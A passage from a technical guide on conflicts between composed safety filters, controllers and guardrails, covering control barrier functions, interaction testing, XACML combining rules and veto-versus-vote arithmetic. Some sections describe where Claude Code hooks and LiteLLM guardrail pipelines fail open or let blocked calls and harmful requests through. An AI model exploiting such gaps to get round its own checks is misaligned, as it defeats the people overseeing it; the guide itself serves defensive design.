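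Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give a compatibility test for a single state. Each inequality has the form cᵢ + dᵢu ≥ 0. The inequalities are compatible if every set of non-negative weights that cancels the u terms gives a weighted sum of the cᵢ that is zero or more. The robot's inequalities are −0.5 − u ≥ 0 and −0.2 + u ≥ 0. Weights of 1 cancel u and leave −0.7, so the filters are incompatible. The test puts no limit on u, so a faster robot would face the same conflict.

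*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) accounts for the limits on commands. For each state, it calculates c(x), the largest margin by which a single available command can satisfy every inequality. A negative value means that the functions are incompatible at that state, and the robot's value is −0.35.

To check a whole region, their program divides it into small cubes and calculates c(x) at the centre of each. It uses a bound on how quickly the inequalities can change between neighbouring states to calculate how far from the centre a positive result must still hold. If that distance doesn't cover the cube, the program divides the remainder into smaller cubes and repeats the calculation. It stops if it finds an incompatible state.

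The example has two state variables, two commands and two barrier functions that keep the state inside a ring. With each command limited to between −3 and 3, the program proved the functions compatible in 169 seconds on a laptop. With the same functions but limits of −2 and 2, it found an incompatible state in 23 seconds. A worn motor could therefore create an irreconcilable conflict between two filters that nobody has edited. This is a reason to record the assumed limits in each filter's contract. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits only small systems.

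Engineers can also design filters to be compatible from the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities are compatible if the commands can steer each quantity independently, but their proof doesn't cover limits on the commands. Breeden and Panagou (2022) cover such limits in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*. With their method, engineers can design each barrier function separately and still guarantee that at least one allowed command always satisfies the combined filter. They demonstrated it in a simulation of orientation control.

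*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of whether a suitable command exists throughout a region for linear systems. The tests also identify conflicts that no choice of constants such as α can remove. The corridor has such a conflict, because for any α, no speed satisfies every filter once the gaps are small enough.

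### Recording which requirement yields

When no output satisfies every requirement, the specification has to determine which requirement is relaxed and by how much. A fixed priority relaxes only the lower-ranked requirement. A *slack variable* instead measures how far a requirement falls short, and the system tries to keep the shortfalls small. The robot's requirements then become u ≤ −0.5 + δ₁ for the front and u ≥ 0.2 − δ₂ for the rear, where the slack variables δ₁ and δ₂ cannot be negative.

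The result depends on what "small" means. The table shows four rules, and assumes that the robot and both objects then hold their speeds.

| Rule | Robot's speed | Front gap shrinks at | Rear gap shrinks at | First collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front filter has priority | −0.50 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 1.00 m/s | Rear, after 0.30 s |
| Rear filter has priority | 0.20 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s | Front, after 0.30 s |
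| Minimise the larger of δ₁ and δ₂ | −0.15 m/s | 0.65 m/s | 0.65 m/s | Both, after 0.46 s |
| Minimise 3δ₁² + δ₂² | −0.325 m/s | 0.475 m/s | 0.825 m/s | Rear, after 0.36 s |

Minimising the unweighted sum δ₁ + δ₂ doesn't select a speed, since every speed from −0.5 to 0.2 m/s gives a sum of 0.7. Splitting the violation equally delays the first collision longest, but if the object in front is a person and the one behind is a cushion, it is clearly better to give the front filter priority. None of the formulas includes what the objects are unless someone adds that information.

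Wu and Lyu found the same problem in simulated driving. They divide requirements into non-negotiable ones, which the car must always satisfy, and negotiable ones, which each get a slack variable. The controller first finds the smallest total slack that makes a manoeuvre possible. In one scenario, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The smallest slack comes from edging into the emergency lane, which barely breaks the traffic rule but does little to avoid the crash.

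They therefore add a second step, which allows somewhat more slack and compares manoeuvres by the risk to each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and the person's vulnerability. The controller discards any manoeuvre if another poses no more risk to any road user, then picks the remaining one closest to its original plan. In the red-light scenario, the car accelerates and moves further into the emergency lane. The study contains only two constructed scenarios, and its results depend heavily on how its designers classified the requirements. In both scenarios, they made staying on the drivable area non-negotiable and keeping a safe distance from a pedestrian or cyclist negotiable.

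Relaxing every requirement can also leave almost all of them unmet. In a simulated comparison in *Feasibility-aware Hybrid Control for Motion Planning under Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), a controller that relaxed all its constraints together satisfied only one of its requirements. The paper's method instead chooses which constraints to enforce, so that at least some hold in full.

### Weakening requirements while the system runs

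Chu and colleagues replace a requirement with a weaker one for as long as the conflict lasts, whereas slack lets a controller miss the requirement. They write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the altitude must stay above 5 m for the next two seconds". A *robustness* score measures by how much a requirement is met or missed. If the altitude readings are 6, 3 and 5.5 m, the score is −2, because the lowest reading is 2 m below the limit.

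The system can weaken a requirement by changing its threshold or its time window. A user sets the weakest acceptable version of each requirement in advance. When two controllers conflict, the system uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to search for commands that satisfy both requirements while weakening them as little as possible in total.

Chu and colleagues simulated two drones. One was delivering an organ when its battery ran low. Its landing controller normally required it to land once the charge fell below 40%. The system could lower that threshold to 20%, but could not weaken the requirement to arrive on time. The other drone was on a surveillance mission near the edge of its permitted area, with another drone flying towards it. It normally had to keep a distance of 10 from the pursuer and return to a distance of 20 from the boundary. The system could reduce each distance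 to 2.

Each drone flew 25 random scenarios under four settings, two with weakening and two with a fixed priority for one controller or the other. Weakening gave higher average scores across the two original requirements, partly because a fixed priority gives up one of them by design. The weakest acceptable versions of the requirements are a harder test. The landing requirement stayed above its minimum even in the worst case, but no method could guarantee on-time delivery. Both methods failed on the boundary, where the worst score was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with a fixed priority.

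In some scenarios the surveillance drone reached a position from which it couldn't avoid the boundary. The search then found no solution, and the system carried out one of the two conflicting commands. Chu and colleagues had expected weakening to protect the minimum requirements more reliably than a priority would, but concluded that their results didn't support this. They suggest fixed priorities for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable. A search took 0.28 seconds on average, which fitted into the drone's half-second control cycle. A search of that length would have used more than half of the time the robot in the corridor had left.

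A weakened requirement should also return to full strength when conditions improve. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, added this step to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. In poor visibility, for instance, the vehicle could have 15 seconds instead of 5 to get back near the pipe. Over 100 random scenarios, it inspected an average of 86.10 m of pipe, against 49.63 m with an existing method that used fixed responses, although its results varied more. It also planned new movements for each situation, so changing the requirements doesn't account for the whole gain. The search failed to find a solution in fewer than 2% of the adaptation cycles.

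These methods need requirements that can be partly met. A rule such as "never reveal a password" has no useful halfway version. For tasks made up of separate steps, the designer can list permitted substitutes and a penalty for each. In *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), a team of robots that can't collect samples in one region may collect them in two others, at a penalty of 5. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), which covers logical rules about what a system may assume and what it must guarantee, argues that weakening a rule often gives a much better result than deleting it. The contract should therefore allow a rule to be weakened as well as switched off.

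### Components that learned their rules

A learned filter usually has no written definition of Sᵢ(x). Its developer can test individual outputs and measure error rates, but neither reveals the whole set, so it is hard to show that an intersection is empty. Suppose a model generates 20 replies and none passes both of two learned filters. Even if each reply independently had a 5% chance of passing both, all 20 would fail 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The filters may also have rejected a good reply by mistake.

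Partial specifications are still possible. Ordinary code can check that an output has the right format, that the agent has permission for an action, that a cited source exists and that figures add up. Song combines such checks with a second model that grades qualities like faithfulness to the evidence, and an output must pass both kinds of check. For safety rules, an output also fails if the grader can't reach a verdict.

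Written rules can also govern an agent's tool calls. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) first checks whether each proposed call meets its preconditions. A solver then checks whether the call is consistent with the rules and the current state. The solver uses a version of the rules with references to time removed, so this check alone can't establish that a promised later step will happen.

For behaviour that rules can't capture, the contract can refer to a set of test situations. Song uses pass^k, which requires an agent to succeed in all k repeated trials. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would pass five independent trials only 77% of the time. Song's template requires a pass^k rate of 100% for rules on safety and abstention, and at least 95% for quality. Even a perfect result covers only the situations tested.

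Definite refusals and acceptances can sometimes show whether a conflict can be resolved, without a full description of what each component accepts. If the written prohibitions of two components together rule out every available output, the conflict is irreconcilable, however well the models perform. But if the owners of both components have approved a fixed fallback for a situation, such as a message that passes the customer to an employee, at least one output is acceptable to both. If a learned filter blocks that message, that is an error, and the filter's developer can add the message to the test collection.

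## Testing components together

Written contracts give a tester something to check, first with each component alone and then with all of them running. For two components, A and B, the *isolation test* takes three runs on the same input:

1. Run A without B and check A's requirement.
2. Run B without A and check B's requirement.
3. Run both and check both requirements.

If each component passes its tests alone but the pair fails, the failure comes from combining them. The length filter and the notice filter from the previous section each handle the 90-word answer correctly alone. When both run, with the length filter first, the reply exceeds the 100-word limit. If the length filter let a 120-word answer through when run alone, that would be an ordinary bug in the filter.

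Skipping one of the single runs saves time, but it can make a plain defect look like an interaction failure. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) assigned each safety requirement to one driving feature. They counted an interaction failure when the whole car broke a requirement that the responsible feature had met when running alone in the same scenario. If a faulty cruise control accelerated for no reason and the car hit a pedestrian, this method would count an interaction failure, because the pedestrian feature alone would have stopped the car. Running the cruise control alone would expose the fault.

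Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single run of each kind proves little. Suppose A and B each pass 95% of their runs alone. If their mistakes are unrelated and they don't interfere with each other, the pair should pass about 90% of the time. The chance of ten or more failures in 20 joint runs would then be less than 1 in 100,000, so a tester who sees that many has almost certainly found an interaction. If B inspects text that A writes, the tester can still test B alone by saving A's text and feeding it to B.

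### The number of combinations

For ten components, there is a lot to test:

| What to test | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 |
| Triples | 120 |
| All combinations of two or more | 1,013 |
| Orders in which all ten can run | 3,628,800 |

At one second per test, trying every order on a single input would take 42 days. Fortunately, any order and its reverse together place every pair both ways round, so two runs would have exposed the clash between the weather and smiley plugins, provided no other plugin interfered. Two runs can still miss a failure that needs three components in a particular order. (Shuffling is also a useful check on an arbiter that receives its proposals as a list.)

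*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of runs by checking many combinations in each run. It uses a *covering array*, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes as a set of tests that covers every combination of a chosen number of values. If that number is two, every pair of values that can occur together must appear in at least one test. Programs such as ACTS and PICT generate these arrays.

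With ten components that are each either on or off, six tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of every pair. Each component is on in three of the first five tests. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each component can have a different set of three. Any two sets overlap, so every pair runs together at least once. No two sets are the same, so each component in a pair also runs at least once without the other. The sixth test has every component off, which covers the remaining combination for every pair.

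This design covers all 45 pairs, but 30 of the 120 triples never run together, so it would miss some conflicts like the one in the previous section, where every pair of the three filters had an acceptable output but all three together had none. Arrays that cover every triple need more tests and can still miss conflicts among four components.

Two components that have run together may still conflict in ways the tests missed. The array specifies which components are on but not which input they receive, and many conflicts occur only with particular inputs. A third component can also hide a conflict. If a safety filter blocks the reply, testers won't see that two other filters would have garbled it until someone relaxes the safety filter.

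Testers should test the full system in any case, because that is what people will use. When it fails, the tester can remove one component and run the same input again. If the system still fails, the tester leaves that component out; otherwise, the tester puts it back. After ten such runs, the remaining components are usually the ones needed to reproduce the failure, and the isolation test can start with them.

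### How many random inputs are enough

If a conflict occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a filter and an agent conflict on 1 input in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the conflict at least once. Ten thousand tests give only a 63% chance. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the conflict rate. A service that sends a million replies a day would meet this conflict about 100 times a day.

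The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones and that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic checker detects only half of the failures, the number of tests doubles from 30,000 to 60,000. If each test is a two-minute simulation, even 30,000 tests take 1,000 hours.

Testers can avoid most of this work by choosing the inputs. Two filters that each rewrite 1% of replies, independently of each other, will both rewrite about 1 reply in 10,000. If the tester collects replies that the first filter has rewritten, the second will act on about 1 in 100 of them. About 300 tests then give a 95% chance of seeing both filters act on the same reply. This method works for conflicts that arise when both filters act, and the tester has to know which two filters to suspect.

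### Searching for failures between driving features

*Search-based testing* needs less prior knowledge. A program scores each test by how close it came to a failure, then makes new tests by combining and altering the best ones. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used this method in 2018 on SafeDrive, a partly self-driving system from the company IEE, with four features:

- Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.
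- Traffic-sign recognition obeys stop signs and speed limits.
- Pedestrian protection brakes for people.
- Emergency braking brakes for other objects.

All four components can brake and accelerate, and an arbiter decides which command takes effect. Each simulated test specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead of it and a pedestrian, and also the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog.

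The search program, FITEST, had a separate goal for each combination of a branch of the arbiter's rules and a safety requirement. It scored each test against each goal, from 3 down to 0:

| Score | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | The branch did not run. |
| Above 1, up to 2 | The branch ran, but the arbiter did not replace the responsible feature's command with a less safe one. |
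| Above 0, up to 1 | The arbiter made such a replacement, but the car still met the requirement. |
| 0 | The arbiter made such a replacement, and the car broke the requirement. |

Within each band, a formula turns the remaining distance d into d/(d + 1). Suppose the pedestrian protection feature commands 80% braking, but the arbiter applies another feature's 40%. If the car's closest distance to the pedestrian is 3 m, the test scores 3/4, or 0.75. A test with a closest distance of 1 m scores 0.5, so the search is more likely to build on that one.

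Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones, using the same search algorithm. They tested two versions of SafeDrive with different arbitration rules and repeated each 12-hour search 20 times. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found.

| What the score rewarded | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running every branch of the arbiter | 0.4 | 1.8 |
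| Running every branch and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The full score, with unsafe replacements | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search, including those that found almost nothing, ran all of the arbiter's branches. Passing a test suite that runs every arbitration rule is therefore weak evidence that the rules are safe. IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures. They agreed that all four came from interactions, said they hadn't known about any of them, and found ways to prevent them by changing the arbiter.

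The experiment didn't include purely random testing, so it doesn't measure how much the search improves on it. The full score also depends on knowing which of two commands is safer. Treating more braking as safer was reasonable in these simulations because there was no car behind. Text filters have no such natural scale, though some requirements supply one, such as the number of words over a limit. The score is also based partly on whether commands are replaced, so it is good at finding direct conflicts but helps less with indirect ones, where each feature's command takes effect and the combined result causes harm.

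### Repairing the arbitration rules

Once a test has exposed a bad rule, a program can search for a repair too. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called ARIEL that repaired two systems with the same four features and 204 arbitration rules each. ARIEL can change a threshold, reverse a comparison, change an arithmetic operation or move a rule up or down the order. It focuses on the rules in force when the failure occurred and gives more weight to severe failures. It also stores partial repairs, so it can build on a change that fixes one failure while it searches for fixes to the others.

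In one failure, the car was following a speeding car towards a sign that limited the speed to 50. The rule for following the other car came before the rule for obeying the sign, so the car kept speeding. ARIEL swapped the two rules and changed a distance threshold so that the car would slow down before it reached the sign.

The first system came with nine tests, of which four failed, and the second with seven, of which two failed. ARIEL made all the tests pass in every one of 20 attempts per system, after an average of 5 and 11 hours. The researchers gave three simpler methods 16 hours each:

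| Method | First system, all 4 failures fixed | Second system, both failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ARIEL | 20 of 20 attempts | 20 of 20 |
| Random repairs, possibly several changes at once | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Random repairs, one change at a time | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Genetic programming, which improves a pool of repairs | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Genetic programming did badly largely because simulation was slow. One run of the test suite took 20 or 30 minutes, and genetic programming had to test ten candidate repairs per round, so it never got past two rounds.

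An obvious weakness of these repairs is that the same tests both guided ARIEL and judged it. Nine tests can't show that a changed threshold is right in other traffic. The researchers argued that larger suites weren't needed because the existing ones ran every branch of the rules, but their own 2018 experiment showed that running every branch guarantees little. It would be safer to run a new search for failures on the repaired rules before accepting them.

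ARIEL also can't add a missing rule. When engineers on the project were asked to repair the failures themselves, they nearly always proposed adding a rule. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that changing existing rules was better where possible, because a long list of rules is hard to maintain and each new rule can introduce new faults.

### Newer tests of driving systems and agents

The arbiter in SafeDrive and its successors was a list of rules that an engineer could read and reorder, but a learned arbiter has no such list. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes methods that repair neural networks by locating and changing faulty weights, the numbers a network learns in training. *FixDrive* (2025) works on the behaviour of the whole car by generating changes to the driving strategy of Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese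 company Baidu. Its evaluation applied 22 of these changes across eight everyday scenarios, such as overtaking and making a U-turn.

Search-based testing now also covers several self-driving cars at once. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a vehicle that follows a fixed script. When a second self-driving car takes the scripted vehicle's place, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each changes course in response to the other. An isolation test that uses a recording of the other component can miss this kind of failure, because the recording can't react.

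Their program, EVITA, looks for scenarios with many different interactions and as few cars as possible. It records an interaction when a car changes its planned path and another car, a traffic light or a sign is the likely reason. It then marks on a grid how far the plan shifted forwards, backwards or sideways, and scores a test higher if it produces a new kind of reaction. Cavaleri and colleagues report that EVITA produced more varied interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier program for testing several cars, on Apollo and on a second driving system called FrenetiX. The cars don't share controls, so the result doesn't measure conflicts inside one car. A tester could still adapt the grid for filters by recording how each filter's edit changes when another filter is on, and looking for inputs that produce new kinds of change.

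*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that a car can fail from a fault in one module or from interactions among perception, planning and control. It finds that recent testing methods, including ones that use language models to write scenarios, still do not consistently uncover rare, serious failures.

Tests of language-model agents have the same difficulty. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) drew batches of 10 to 100 tests from a pool of 1,000 to look for unsafe tool calls. Larger batches exposed a wider range of unsafe patterns, but each increase added less than the one before, and the paper describes complete coverage as unattainable in practice. It tested agents one at a time, so conflicts between agents would add to the patterns that tests need to find.

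### Repairing one output at a time

When a combined system fails, the team also has to decide which component to improve. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, had people repair one component's output at a time and measured the effect on the final result. They tested the image-captioning system mentioned in the first section, which had three learned components in a row. A detector listed words for what it found in a picture. A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

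For 1,000 pictures, paid online workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components, and asked workers to rate the new captions.

| Output that people repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
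| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Even perfect reranking could not give every picture a good caption, because for 19.2% of the pictures most workers found no good caption among the ten.

Some repairs made captions worse. In one picture of a teddy bear, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption included a person who wasn't there, apparently because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. When workers corrected only the activities in the word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop is only seven pictures in 1,000 and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues also saw that the language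 model sometimes wrote nonsense, such as "A woman holding an office", when given a correct list of activities. A later component may also have learned to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, so that it performs worse when they are removed.

The captioning models are long out of date, but the 2026 experiment with pairs of coding agents described in the first section showed that good components can still perform badly together. A more important difference is that the captioning components ran in sequence, so repairing the detector changed what the language model received. When filters inspect the same draft in parallel, repairing one filter's decision leaves the other's unchanged.

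Substituting a correct output also works well when components share an output. Suppose an arbiter receives decisions from two filters and sends a bad reply. An expert replaces the first filter's decision with the correct one, and the tester runs the arbiter again. If the reply is now right, the first filter's mistake caused the bad reply. The tester then does the same for the second filter alone, and finally for both together. If the reply is still bad when both decisions are correct, more training for the filters won't help, because either the arbiter handles the decisions badly or the two requirements conflict. In the earlier example of a reply about a named patient's illness, the expert would leave both decisions unchanged because both were already correct.

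### Tests that must pass whatever else is installed

The developer of one component often doesn't know what other people will install beside it. Kästner and colleagues suggest that each component come with tests of its own contribution, which should pass in any system that includes the component. The weather plugin's test would check that a post with a weather tag ends up showing the weather. The test passes when the plugin is alone and fails if the smiley plugin has already broken the tag, so it reveals the conflict even if the test's author doesn't know about the smiley plugin.

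With ten components, the team then has ten sets of tests to run on the full system, rather than one for each of 1,013 combinations. The tests have to examine the final output, after any merging of edits, because an earlier version may have been fine even if the final one is not. They also have to allow for legitimate interference. A test that requires a refund agent to pay every refund that is due would fail whenever the fraud detector correctly froze an account. A better test would accept either the payment or a handover to an employee, as the agent's contract does.

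The test for a learned component can be a collection of examples. Kästner and colleagues propose that a car's traffic-light detector should reliably recognise obvious traffic lights whatever the other components do. Suppose it recognises 980 of 1,000 examples alone and 975 in the full car. In the full car, it could have missed five examples that it recognised alone, or missed 25 of them and recognised 20 new ones. The tester should compare the results example by example and run the isolation test on those the detector recognised only when alone.

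The team should rerun all these tests after any model update, even if the new model scores better by itself. In the captioning study, correcting one component's output could make the final caption worse. A new model may also phrase its replies differently, so that a filter that used to leave them unchanged now rewrites them. Updating one of ten components affects 9 of the 45 pairs, 36 of the 120 triples and 511 of all 1,013 combinations, and earlier joint tests of those combinations are now weak evidence. Retesting all 511 is impractical, but the ten sets of contribution tests are manageable. The team should also test inputs that caused past conflicts, because an update can bring an old failure back.

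## Combining decisions to permit or refuse

Some components can only permit an output or refuse it, and the arbiter has to combine their decisions into one. Access-control systems, which decide who may open a file or change a record, have long had rules for this. XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, includes a well-known set.

An XACML check doesn't always return Permit or Deny. A draft OASIS glossary also lists NotApplicable, which means the policy doesn't cover the request, and Indeterminate, which usually means something went wrong during the check. The 2013 edition of XACML from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, contains six main rules for combining these results. The table applies when a check that crashes could have refused.

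| Rule | How it works | One permits, one refuses | One permits, one crashes | None applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Any refusal wins | Refuse | Error | Not applicable |
| Permit overrides | Any permission wins | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| Deny unless permit | Refuse unless some check permits | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| Permit unless deny | Permit unless some check refuses | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
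| First applicable | The first check that applies decides | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Not applicable |
| Only one applicable | Exactly one policy may apply | Error | Error | Not applicable |

Deny overrides is a *veto rule*, under which a single refusal blocks the output. Deny unless permit lets one permission outweigh any number of refusals, although its name sounds stricter. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson warn in *The Logic of XACML* that the standard defines its rules in English prose, which people can misread.

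Majority voting isn't among the six. *Access control policy combining* (2009) points out that policy languages were hard to extend with new rules, and that earlier formal systems couldn't express a majority. A majority rule also has to specify how to count checks that return no verdict. If two of five filters refuse, one permits and two crash, the refusals are a majority of the verdicts returned but not of the five filters.

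### Claude Code's hooks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a veto rule to its own tool calls. Users can attach *hooks*, which are programs that run at set points, such as just before the agent runs a shell command. Some hooks are ordinary scripts. Others put a question to a Claude model, or start a second agent that can read the files involved. As Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains, all the hooks that match a call run in parallel, and Claude Code combines their answers once every hook has finished. The most restrictive answer applies, in this order:

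1. *Deny* cancels the call.
2. *Defer* pauses the run so that another program can collect an answer and resume it later.
3. *Ask* shows the user a permission prompt.
4. *Allow* skips that prompt.

If a hook returns no decision, the call still goes through the usual permission checks. Even a hook that returns "allow" can't override a deny rule in the user's settings.

A denial doesn't stop the other hooks from acting. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs every shell command, and another denies any command that contains "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders. When the agent tries to delete a folder, the second hook blocks the command but the first still logs it, so the log isn't a reliable list of what the agent did. Emailing a customer or deducting money from a budget for a blocked command would cause more trouble, so actions like these belong in a hook that runs after the tool call.

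Hooks can also rewrite a call. If two hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code doesn't merge the versions or guarantee which one will run, and Anthropic advises users to avoid this. For example, if one hook removes a password from a command and another restricts the command to a test server, the command that runs could still contain the password or reach the live server.

A rewrite could also go unchecked if it comes after the original was approved. Claude Code guards against this in auto mode, where an automatic reviewer can approve calls in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code can deny a call that a hook changed after the review. The agent can then submit the changed call for review. If it repeats that call exactly, Claude Code ignores any further rewrite, so the version that runs is the one that was reviewed.

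By default, if a hook's script crashes, is missing or exceeds its time limit (normally ten minutes), the call usually continues through the normal permission checks. A script can block a call by exiting with code 2, or by exiting with code 0 and printing a "deny" decision. Code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, usually lets the call continue, so a script that crashes on an unfamiliar command may permit it. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for scripts and web-based checks. Callback hooks in Anthropic's developer kit block the call when they time out. On Windows, some failed scripts block the call only if Git Bash is missing, so the same settings can behave differently on two computers.

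Some decisions in Claude Code don't follow the veto rule. When another program handles the permission prompt, it runs at the same time as the hooks for permission requests, and the first decision takes effect, so the result can depend on timing. On some machines without centrally managed settings, a *mod*, a plugin that runs inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a hook has blocked.

### Parallel checks and sequences

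LiteLLM, software that passes requests from applications to language models, can combine filters, which it calls guardrails, in two ways. Under the simple policy in its *Policy Flow Builder*, all guardrails run in parallel and any failure blocks the request. In a *pipeline*, they run in order, and the developer can set whether each pass or failure makes the pipeline continue to the next step, allow the request, block it or return a prepared message.

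In one of LiteLLM's examples, a fast filter checks each request first. The pipeline allows requests that pass and sends the rest to a stricter filter, which makes the final decision. The pipeline therefore blocks only what both filters refuse, and the strict filter never checks harmful requests that the fast one misses. Suppose each filter wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and catches 90% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the pipeline wrongly refuses only 0.04% of legitimate requests but catches only 81% of harmful ones.

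Another example is running the same filter twice, in case a temporary fault caused the first failure. If the filter's answers vary from run to run, the second run also gives a harmful request another chance to pass.

Running filters in sequence helps when one of them rewrites the text. A privacy filter can mask personal data and pass the masked text to the next filter, which checks the text that the model will receive. If the filters ran in parallel, the others would check the unmasked original.

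### The arithmetic of vetoes and votes

Suppose five filters each wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate outputs. Under a veto rule, an output gets through only if all five permit it. If their errors are independent, all five permit a legitimate output 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time, so the system refuses 9.6% of legitimate outputs. That rate falls to 2% if all five wrongly refuse the same outputs, and rises to 10% if their errors never overlap.

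A three-of-five majority behaves very differently. If each filter independently refuses an output with probability p, the majority refuses it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each filter wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate outputs (p = 2%), the majority would wrongly refuse about 78 in a million, or 0.008%, while the veto would wrongly refuse about 96,000 in a million. If each filter catches 90% of harmful outputs (p = 90%), the majority would catch 99.1% of them.

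The low error rates for voting in these figures depend on the filters making errors independently. If the filters instead share half of their errors, all five wrongly refuse the same 1% of legitimate outputs and wrongly permit the same 5% of harmful ones, and each filter makes the rest of its errors independently.

| The system refuses if | Legitimate outputs refused, independent errors | Legitimate outputs refused, half shared | Harmful outputs caught, independent errors | Harmful outputs caught, half shared |
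|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter refuses | 9.6% | 5.9% | 99.999% | 95.0% |
| At least three refuse | 0.008% | 1.0% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| All five refuse | Almost none | 1.0% | 59.0% | 72.5% |

When half the errors are shared, a majority vote wrongly refuses about 130 times as many outputs as a calculation that assumes independent errors would predict. The majority vote still seems better than the veto, which refuses almost five more legitimate outputs in every 100 and catches only about one more harmful output in every 1,000.

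Voting can also do worse than a single filter. If errors always occurred in exactly three of the five filters at once, the majority would wrongly refuse 3.3% of legitimate outputs (five times 2%, divided by three). By the same reasoning, it would catch only 83.3% of harmful ones.

A vote makes sense only among filters that enforce the same requirement. If one filter checks for personal data and four check for other things, a majority vote would release a patient's medical record by four to one. A designer could instead have several privacy filters vote on privacy, and block the output if it fails any one requirement.

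### Why filters make the same mistakes

Developers often train filters on similar examples or build them from the same models, so many filters can make the same mistake on harmless text that sounds dangerous. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 guardrail configurations, some of which used the same model with different instructions. All 22 scored lower on harmless prompts that resembled attacks than on ordinary requests. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.553 to 0.895 on the attack-like prompts and from 0.907 to 1.000 on the ordinary requests.

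This suggests shared weaknesses, but the study doesn't report how often the guardrails failed on the same prompts, so it doesn't measure correlation. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they tested.

To measure correlation, a tester runs every filter on the same labelled outputs and keeps every verdict. Suppose filters A and B each wrongly refuse 200 of 10,000 legitimate outputs. If their errors were independent, they would both refuse about four of the same outputs. If they both refuse 100, the correlation is

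(0.01 − 0.02²) / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.49,

where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. The tester should repeat this for harmful outputs, because two filters can miss the same attacks without raising the same false alarms.

Applying each candidate rule to the recorded verdicts and counting the mistakes is easier than choosing a rule from pairwise correlations, which don't determine how often three filters fail together. A pipeline that stops early leaves some verdicts out, so every filter should run on every output during the measurement, even if the filters later run in sequence. The harmful examples should include deliberate attacks, since attackers look for outputs that get past all the filters.

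### What extra filters cost in practice

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured what a second check adds. Jev is a model that returns a probability, in this case that a text is harmful. They placed it in front of a small language model and sent 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many with alarming words.

The simple system blocked any prompt that scored at least 0.50. The tiered system blocked prompts that scored at least 0.90 and admitted those below 0.30. For scores in between, the language model answered and Jev then checked the answer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also adjusted the thresholds so that both systems refused the same share of harmless prompts.

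| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Simple | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Simple, adjusted | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, adjusted | 3.9% | 4.0% |

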